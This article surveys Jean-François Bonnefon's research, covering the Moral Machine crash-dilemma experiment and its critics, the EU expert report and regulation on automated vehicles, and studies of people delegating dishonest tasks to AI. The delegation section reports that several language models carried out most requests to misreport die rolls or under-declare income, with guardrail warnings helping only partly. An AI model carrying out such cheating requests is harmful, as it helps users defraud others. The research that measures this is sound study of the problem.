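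The site opened on 23 June 2016, the day the paper appeared, and was meant only as a companion to it. It crashed after thirty minutes, and its two developers had a flight to catch that day. It later reached the front page of Reddit twice, and YouTubers filmed themselves playing it. The popular format limited what the team could learn about participants. Awad said in *Engaging people in this discussion will increase trust* that the team would have liked to know much more about them but had to keep questions and text to a minimum.

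A visitor sees a car that cannot avoid a crash and chooses between two outcomes. Each outcome kills one group of one to five characters and spares the other. The dilemmas vary nine factors:

- humans or pets
- more or fewer lives
- young or old
- women or men
- fit or overweight people
- higher or lower social status
- passengers or pedestrians
- pedestrians crossing legally or illegally
- staying on course or swerving

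Visitors judge 13 dilemmas per session, out of about 26 million possible ones. The team estimated each preference by conjoint analysis, a method for working out how much each feature matters from choices between options that differ in several features at once. For age, the estimate is:

preference for the young = P(spared, if young) − P(spared, if old)

The site assigns the other features at random, so they roughly balance out over millions of choices. For instance, young pedestrians in the scenarios jaywalk about as often as old ones. The estimate for age was 0.49, which corresponds to sparing the young about three times out of four when one group is young and the other old.

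### Results and country clusters

In *The Moral Machine experiment* (*Nature*, 2018), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues analysed nearly 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The accepted manuscript gives the number of participants as over 2.3 million. Their strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Preferences for sparing women, fit people and people of higher status were weaker, and participants cared little whether the car swerved. Among the individual characters, they most often spared a baby in a stroller, followed by a girl, a boy and a pregnant woman. They spared criminals less often than dogs but more often than cats.

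About 493,000 visitors also filled in a survey about themselves. Age, education, gender, income, politics and religion made little difference to their choices, and none of them reversed a preference. For example, men and women both preferred to spare women, though women did so more strongly.

Countries differed more. The researchers took the 130 countries with at least 100 participants and grouped those with similar preferences. They found three large clusters:

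- **Western:** North America and much of Europe.
- **Eastern:** many Asian and Islamic countries, including Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. The preferences for the young and for people of higher status were weaker here.
- **Southern:** Latin America, plus France and some places with French influence. Here the preference for humans over pets was weaker, and the preferences for women, the young, the fit and people of higher status were stronger.

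Participants from poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more lenient towards jaywalkers, and those from countries with more economic inequality favoured high-status characters more. The preference for sparing women was stronger where women had better prospects of health and survival. Joseph Henrich, a Harvard anthropologist and co-author, seemed to describe the opposite pattern in an interview for *Making a moral machine* (Farrow, 2018), where he said that greater gender inequality went with more favouritism towards women. The published analysis is more reliable on this point.

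The main weakness is that participants chose whether to take part. Awad and colleagues acknowledged that the sample might not match any country's population and told policymakers not to treat the results as the final word. They were somewhat reassured that the clusters resembled known cultural groupings. The resemblance suggests that the answers aren't just noise, but it doesn't show that the average visitor from a country thinks like the average resident. The dilemmas also specify exactly who everyone is and who will die, information that no real car has.

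### Who did what

Accounts of who made the Moral Machine differ. The introduction to Bonnefon's article in CNRS News names him as the simulator's developer. In *The autonomous car*, a Politique Internationale interview from about 2025, he credits the project to "the team I lead at CNRS". Awad says that Rahwan suggested the website, and Henrich told Farrow that Rahwan and Awad "did most of the heavy lifting".

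The statement of contributions in the *Nature* paper by Awad and colleagues is probably the most reliable source on who did what. According to the statement, Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon planned the research, and they designed the experiment with Awad and Dsouza. Awad and Dsouza built the platform and collected the data. Bonnefon is not among the five people listed for the data analysis, but all eight authors interpreted the results and wrote the paper.

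Bonnefon was therefore one of three people behind the project, and he did not build the site or lead the team that built it. He was the only author with a CNRS affiliation, and his year at MIT came after the launch. Translation or editing may partly explain his wording in the interview, since his 2017 article describes the project as joint work and names all eight researchers.

### *The Car That Knew Too Much*

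Bonnefon told the story of the project in a short book, published in French in 2019 and in English two years later as *The Car That Knew Too Much* (Bonnefon, 2021). It begins with the early surveys on whether a car should hit one person instead of ten, then explains why agreement on saving the most lives doesn't settle the matter, since buyers also care about their own safety. The journal articles leave out most of the project's history. On *Moral Machine*, his web page about the research, Rahwan calls the book excellent and recommends it for the full story, though he is not a neutral judge.

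The trade magazine *Publishers Weekly* also reviewed *The Car That Knew Too Much* favourably, calling the analysis "enlightening" and praising Bonnefon's tact and curiosity. It credited him with building the Moral Machine website.

### Would people rather treat everyone equally?

The Moral Machine makes visitors choose between groups and has no option for treating them equally. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, the psychologists Bigman and Gray (2020) argued that the missing option created much of the apparent preference for treating people unequally. They surveyed about 2,350 people in the United States and Britain. Some had to say, for instance, whether cars should kill men to save women or the reverse, while others could also choose to treat both equally.

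When participants had to choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7% preferred to save women, but 97.9% chose equal treatment when it was an option. About 80% also wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally. The main exception was that most people still wanted the car to save the larger number of lives. In a further study, almost 90% of 993 Americans preferred a car whose decisions depended only on the situation, such as the number of people, over one whose decisions also depended on age, gender and status.

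The Moral Machine team replied in the same issue of *Nature*. They pointed out that the first two options in the main study contained the word "kill" and the third did not, though one could just as accurately describe equal treatment as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray had tried a less flattering wording in another study, and the share of people who chose equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. Large majorities still wanted cars to ignore gender, fitness and status.

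The team also had unpublished data from sliders that the site's visitors could set after their 13 dilemmas. Each slider showed how much a factor should matter, with equal treatment at the midpoint. Among 585,531 people who used them, the preferences for humans, more lives, the young and law-abiding pedestrians remained strong. The most common answer for gender, fitness and social status was equal treatment, even though the same visitors had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas. The team accepted that the dilemmas had probably picked up a bias that people would not want a car to act on.

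This reply is convincing about the wording but does not settle the question of age. Each slider started at the site's estimate of the visitor's own preference, which may have influenced where people left it, and visitors had just answered 13 dilemmas about whom a car should kill. Most people want to save more lives however the question is worded, but whether they want cars to favour children seems to depend on how they are asked.

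### Single crashes and general rules

In *Why the moral machine is a monster*, the philosopher Abby Everett Jaques (2019) thinks the design is built around the wrong question. In her words, "an algorithm isn't a person, it's a policy". Unlike a driver's choice in a single crash, a rule in a car's software applies to every crash and changes how people can live. She therefore wants to ask what kind of world a rule would create.

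Jaques imagines a supermarket car park where cars always spare children at the expense of the elderly. Children run about safely, while old people are almost certain to be hit and so lose access to public places. If cars swerve onto the pavement to avoid people in the road, everyone has a reason to walk in the road. A rule that sacrifices jaywalkers amounts to a death penalty for a minor offence. Thinking about rules also brings up options that the website leaves out, such as guardrails, better crossings, or leaving the remaining cases to chance.

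The car park example is an exaggeration, because the dilemmas concern crashes that no braking can prevent, and a rule for such rare cases would not make cars swerve around a car park. But her main point still holds, because even a small extra risk is unfair if it always falls on the same people. Bigman and Gray's results also give it some support. When they asked how cars in general should be programmed, most people rejected distinctions that visitors to the Moral Machine had made.

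Awad and colleagues argued that even a rule all ethicists accepted would be useless if the public refused to ride in cars that followed it. This answers the criticism that they confused popularity with morality, since they never claimed that a majority vote makes a rule right. But their argument doesn't address the criticism that people might answer differently if they thought about the consequences of a rule.

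### Do such crashes ever happen?

Engineers and roboticists have complained since the launch that cars will almost never face such a choice. Awad and Dsouza recall a machine learning researcher saying that the trolley problem "wasn't critical even for trolleys".

In their paper on the social dilemma, Bonnefon and colleagues first answered that even very unlikely events will happen once millions of cars are on the road, and that programmers need a rule in advance anyway. In the *Nature* paper, the team added that nobody knows how rare the dilemmas are, because drivers who die can't report them and survivors may not have noticed that they had a choice.

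Awad later gave a better answer, conceding that a car will never face these specific dilemmas but arguing that it still distributes risk. Suppose self-driving cars crash much less often than human drivers, but 80% of their crashes involve cyclists. Many people would find this unacceptable even though the roads are safer overall. Ordinary decisions about speed and distance can shift risk from one group to another in this way, even if no car ever chooses between two victims.

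This argument is a better reason to study the subject than to rely on the Moral Machine's data, which record choices between certain deaths. People may think differently about small changes in risk. Bonnefon himself told Politique Internationale that one can't build the future of the car industry by spending months or years on the rarest accident scenarios.

### What the data are for

Bonnefon doesn't want lawmakers simply to follow the results, a position he set out in Libération (2017) and, in English, in CNRS News a few weeks later. A German expert report had just rejected any rule that would let cars choose victims by age. Bonnefon did not dispute its ethics, but he predicted outrage the first time a car sacrificed a child to avoid risking an adult's life. Such outrage could turn people against self-driving cars. He wrote that the research aimed to anticipate these reactions and assess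 the harm they could do, not to push lawmakers into giving people what they want.

The *Nature* paper is less consistent. It tells policymakers that they need not favour children, but that if they don't, they should be ready to explain why and to deal with the backlash. Yet it also calls the three strongest preferences "building blocks" for machine ethics, and anticipates machines that "unerringly follow these moral preferences" once a community has decided what is right. Bonnefon's position also has a practical difficulty, because a government that wants people to adopt the cars, and expects outrage to deter them, has a strong reason to give in to public preferences whether or not researchers advise it. *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines*, a 2020 article Bonnefon co-wrote with Awad, Dsouza and others, acknowledges that such surveys raise numerous concerns and that the public and the experts disagree.

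Other researchers have since used the dilemmas to test language models. In *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, Ahmad and Takemoto (2025) gave the dilemmas to 52 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama, and estimated each model's preferences by conjoint analysis. Among the open models, larger ones tended to be closer to the human results, but newer versions were not consistently closer than older ones. The human results came from the Moral Machine, so a model that matched them perfectly would also favor saving executives over homeless people.

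## Policy advice and research on delegating to AI

Bonnefon thought lawmakers should know what the public wants from self-driving cars but shouldn't simply obey it. From June 2019 he chaired a European Commission expert group on the ethics of driverless mobility, where he could put this view into practice. Around the same time, his research began to shift from what machines should decide to how machines change the people who use them.

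### The European report on driverless cars

The group's rapporteur, the philosopher Filippo Santoni de Sio (2021), lists its fourteen members in *The European Commission report on ethics of connected and automated vehicles*: Bonnefon, four philosophers, four transport engineers, two lawyers, a data scientist, a traffic psychologist and a social scientist. They met six times in a year and tested a draft with researchers, policymakers and industry experts. The members spoke for themselves and not for the Commission, so their twenty recommendations have no legal force. Bonnefon may not agree with every sentence in the group's report.

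In *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues (2020) first argue that an automated car should cause no more physical harm than conventional driving does. This standard applies to each new model and update, and to each category of road user separately. A car that protected its passengers better but hit more cyclists would fail, even if it also lowered emissions.

It is hard to prove that a car meets this standard, because fatal crashes are so rare per kilometre that firm statistics could take decades to collect. Comparisons can also mislead, because drivers at the time mostly used automated functions on motorways, where crashes are few. The group therefore also wanted data on near-collisions and sudden braking, and left the exact benchmark to later work. The European Transport Safety Council welcomed the report but thought this too weak. ETSC's *Ethics of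 automated vehicles* (2020) says the cars should be at least as good as most safe drivers. An average over all drivers is a lower standard because it includes people who are drunk or exhausted.

The experts also objected to designs that demand too much of people. They cite a simulator study in which the automation failed just before a curve, leaving drivers two seconds to react, and none of them kept the car on the road. The group thought that blaming a user for a crash after such a sudden handover would be scapegoating. The concern is realistic, since Awad, Bonnefon and others found the tendency described in the title of their 2020 paper, *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*.

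To avoid both scapegoats and crashes for which nobody answers, the group separated five kinds of responsibility:

- **Obligation:** knowing what you must do to prevent harm.
- **Virtue:** being able and motivated to do it.
- **Accountability:** explaining what happened and your part in it.
- **Culpability:** accepting blame or punishment for a mistake.
- **Liability:** compensating the victims.

An insurance scheme might pay a victim even if nobody is to blame, but the manufacturer would still owe an explanation. The group also wanted at least one person in each organisation involved to understand the system well enough to answer for it.

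The experts worried about fairness in transport services as well as in crashes. An algorithm trained on biased data might associate teenagers or residents of certain districts with damage to vehicles and refuse them rides. The group recommended independent audits to find such problems. It also wanted ordinary people to be able to understand explanations of, for instance, why a car failed to recognise a pedestrian or why one customer got a ride and another didn't.

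### Crash dilemmas without a ranking of victims

Bonnefon was famous for his work on crash dilemmas, but the group he chaired wrote that these were not the only ethical issue in car safety, "nor even the most urgent". It declined to say whom a car should hit. A car that actively selects a victim may violate that person's dignity and break the law. The outcome of each manoeuvre may also be very uncertain, and there is no clear moment at which ordinary driving becomes a dilemma.

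The group therefore treated dilemmas as an extreme case of how cars distribute risk all the time. Regulators can compare each category of road users' share of the harm with its share of time on the road. If cyclists accounted for 4% of the time and 12% of the deaths, to use invented numbers, cars might have to slow down near them or give them more room, as long as the total harm to other road users did not rise. If a car has followed such principles all along, and no reasonable earlier action would have prevented the dilemma, its behaviour in the crash is acceptable by default.

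This departs from what visitors to the Moral Machine chose, because the car never weighs a child's life against a pensioner's. In practice the outcomes may be more similar than this suggests, because the group would allow extra caution around young children, who move unpredictably, and around large groups of pedestrians, where the car may lose track of individuals. Such a car would give extra protection to the young and to larger groups, as the public wanted, without valuing anyone's life more, but similar reasoning would not justify extra protection for executives.

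The approach fits Bonnefon's view of public opinion, since the group asked policymakers to explain the approach to citizens and debate it with them, rather than poll them for rules. But it gives little help to a programmer who wants to know what the car should do in the last second before a crash. A regulator could check how risk is distributed only by collecting data on many crashes, which the group expected to take a long time.

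### The rules that followed

In August 2022 the European Commission adopted technical rules for approving fully automated vehicles, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*. Three of them concern the dilemmas about whom a vehicle should protect. When a risk to human life is unavoidable, the driving system may not weigh people by their personal characteristics. It may not put the lives of people inside the vehicle above those of people outside. It should also take the vulnerability of road users into account.

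The ban on personal characteristics excludes several preferences that visitors expressed on the Moral Machine, including the strong preference for sparing the young. The rule about people outside the vehicle also limits how far a manufacturer can favour its customers. In Bonnefon's early surveys, people said that a law requiring cars to minimise deaths would discourage them from buying one. The European rules differ from that law and have barely tested the prediction so far, because they cover only automated parking and vehicles on set routes or in set areas. Manufacturers could also register no more than 1,500 vehicles of each type a year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) was a step towards removing this limit, starting with automated parking, and did not change the three rules.

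The rule on vulnerability resembles the group's advice about cyclists, but this is not evidence that the group influenced it. The regulation's preamble does not mention the group, and Germany's ethics commission had already rejected the use of age and gender in 2017. For the safety benchmark, manufacturers must consider how "competently and carefully driven" vehicles perform, where data exist. This is closer to what the Transport Safety Council had asked for.

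### How machines change people

By late 2025, sixteen of the twenty latest titles on Bonnefon's publication list mentioned AI, algorithms or machines, and none was about self-driving cars. Rahwan, Bonnefon and many co-authors published an early statement of this wider programme, *Machine behaviour*, in *Nature* in 2019. They proposed studying AI systems somewhat as biologists study animals, by observing what the systems do in their surroundings, and not only as engineering. Their proposal included studying how machines and people influence each other, which nobody can learn from the code alone.

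In *Bad machines corrupt good morals* (2021), the psychologist Nils Köbis, Bonnefon and Rahwan applied this to wrongdoing. They distinguished four roles that a machine can play:

- **Role model:** people see a machine behave badly and copy it.
- **Adviser:** the machine recommends bad behaviour.
- **Partner:** a person and a machine do wrong together.
- **Delegate:** the machine does wrong on a person's behalf.

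From the evidence available in 2021, they concluded that machines were probably no more corrupting than humans as role models or advisers. They were more worried about machines as partners and delegates, because people could profit from the wrongdoing and still feel good about themselves.

### Asking a machine to cheat

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports thirteen experiments on delegating to AI. It appeared in *Nature*, with Bonnefon as one of the senior authors. The team started from the idea that people often pass up a dishonest profit because they don't want to see themselves, or be seen by others, as cheats. Delegating to a machine might weaken this reluctance if it lets people get a dishonest result without explicitly asking for it.

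The researchers used a standard test of honesty. Participants see the result of a die roll in private, report it, and earn one cent per point reported. Over ten rolls, an honest participant earns 35 cents on average, while someone who reports ten sixes earns 60. The stakes are tiny, but other researchers have found that behaviour in this game predicts fare-dodging and deceptive selling.

In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a machine report for them. Those who used a machine instructed it in one of three ways, depending on their randomly assigned group.

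| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Told the machine which number to report for each possible roll | about 75% |
| Chose one of three example datasets to train the machine | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

In a second study of 801 people, those in the machine groups could choose whether to delegate. About half did, whichever method they had, and their honesty rates were almost the same as in the first study.

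The low figures for the datasets and the dial fit the theory, because someone who turns a dial towards profit never has to write "if I roll a 1, report a 6". The fall from 95% to 75% fits less well, because participants in that group had to spell out their cheating in full, and the researchers had not expected such a sharp drop. Perhaps handing over the task makes cheating easier in itself. The dial also offered more ways to cheat a little, since it had seven settings and there were only three datasets, but the main differences remained when the team compared the reported numbers directly.

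### Human and machine agents

Most people now instruct AI in ordinary language, as they would instruct a person. In the third study, 390 participants wrote instructions for both human and machine agents. Participants said about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating, while independent readers put the figure at 40%. There was no reliable evidence that participants asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans to.

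The agents' responses differed much more. Another 975 people acted as human agents, and many refused to cheat even though they had a financial incentive to follow their instructions. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each carried out 98% of the requests for full cheating, and Llama 3.3 carried out 79%. The gap remained when the researchers secretly swapped the instructions, so differences in how people write to machines and to humans did not cause it.

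A fourth study used a tax game instead of the die game. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then had to declare their income and pay 35% of it to the Red Cross, so cheating took money from a charity. On average, they wanted machines to declare 82.9% of their income and humans to declare 85.0%. Across the two games, human agents carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating. The models carried out about 95% in the die game and 60% in the tax game.

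These results support a narrower claim than the paper's title may suggest. People cheated more through some machine interfaces than they did in person, but when they gave written instructions, they requested about as much cheating from a human as from a machine. The larger danger is that machines usually carry out these requests. Köbis and colleagues add that people will delegate more often as AI becomes cheaper and easier to use, which could increase total cheating even if individuals become no less honest.

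### Which guardrails helped

The team then tested whether a short warning would stop the models. One warning was a general reminder about fairness and integrity, one described false reports of die rolls as dishonest, and one banned them outright: "You are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances." The researchers put each warning either in the system message, where a developer sets a model's general behaviour, or at the end of the user's own instructions.

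Warnings generally reduced cheating but usually did not eliminate it. The most effective of the six combinations was an outright ban at the end of the user's instructions. This is inconvenient for developers, who would prefer one general warning for all tasks, because a specific ban requires someone to foresee each kind of cheating and add the right sentence every time. GPT-4, the oldest of the four models, mostly refused to cheat after any of the warnings, while the newer models were harder to influence. The researchers suspect that companies had trained the newer models more strongly to please users, but did not establish the cause.

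They also suggest changes on the human side. After trying all the options, 74% of participants said they would rather do the task themselves in future, including most of those who had cheated. Companies could therefore make it easy not to delegate, and avoid controls like the profit dial, which let people claim they didn't know what the machine would do.

Neither game involves colleagues who might collude or object, and outside the experiments, delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than asking a person. Only cents were at stake, so the experiments can't show how often people would cheat for a year's income. All four models are old by late-2026 standards, and the compliance rates may not hold for current ones. The finding about the dial is less likely to become outdated, because it concerns people's willingness to cheat rather than a particular model's training.

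Bonnefon soon applied the results to a real product. In November 2025, when the company behind the tax software TurboTax was about to offer it inside ChatGPT, he wrote on Bluesky that he would "really want to know about the guardrails being implemented here", since people were likely to ask language models for help with cheating on their taxes and the models were likely to agree. His claim about the models follows closely from the study, but his claim about people is a little strong, given that participants on average wanted to declare more than four-fifths of their income.

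### Fears and imagined technology

For *Fears about Artificial Intelligence across 20 countries and six domains of application*, Bonnefon, Rahwan, Shariff and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people, 500 in each country, about AI doing the work of doctors, judges, managers, care workers, religious workers and journalists. People feared AI more when they thought a job required human qualities, such as warmth or fairness, that AI could not have. Cultures differ in what they expect of a judge or a doctor, and in what they believe AI can do, so this mismatch also helped to predict which countries feared AI in which jobs. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that making AI fairer or warmer would reduce people's fear.

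Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon defended this kind of research in *The science fiction science method*, which *Nature* published in August 2025. They propose studying the future through experiments, rather than describing it in stories as novelists and forecasters do. Researchers would simulate a technology that doesn't exist yet, randomly assign people to different versions of it, and measure how they react. The three had used much the same method in their own surveys on laws for self-driving cars.

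An obvious objection is that people are bad at predicting their own reactions. Someone who swears never to ride in a driverless taxi may take one every day a year after it arrives. The authors accept that this threatens the validity of the results. They suggest limiting the method to suitable technologies and using immersive simulations, so that participants react to an experience and not only to a description.

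Comparisons between versions are also more reliable than absolute numbers, because the difference between groups is still informative if both exaggerate their reluctance equally. This reasoning fails if people would get used to one version faster than the other, which nobody can check until the technology exists. The delegation study avoids the problem because participants used working machines and earned small amounts of real money.

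### Views on risk and regulation

In the delegation study, Bonnefon and his co-authors warn that easy access to AI could cause a surge in unethical behaviour among ordinary users, "not out of malice", but because it removes moral and practical obstacles. Bonnefon also sees uses for AI against misinformation. When countries at the COP30 climate summit promised to fight climate disinformation, he linked on Bluesky to his paper on how generative AI can get sceptics to engage with climate science.

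His most detailed public comments on regulation concern cars. In his interview with Politique Internationale, he said that cars that share the driving with a human are harder to get right, both technically and legally, than cars that drive almost entirely by themselves. He also described a circular problem. A safety ethic demands proof that the cars are safe before anyone launches a large fleet, but only a large fleet can provide the statistics to prove it.

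Bonnefon saw "an urgent need for clarity" about who is responsible after a crash, but expected no definitive rules for at least ten years. Some rules already existed when he said this, but they mainly covered approving vehicles, not deciding who should pay or take the blame. He recalled that carmakers had first promised to accept full responsibility, and that a Mercedes manager then caused an outcry in 2016 by saying that the car's occupants came first. He thinks manufacturers can't settle such questions alone, and wants lawyers, researchers and industry to work out a common system because separate efforts would multiply the legal complications.
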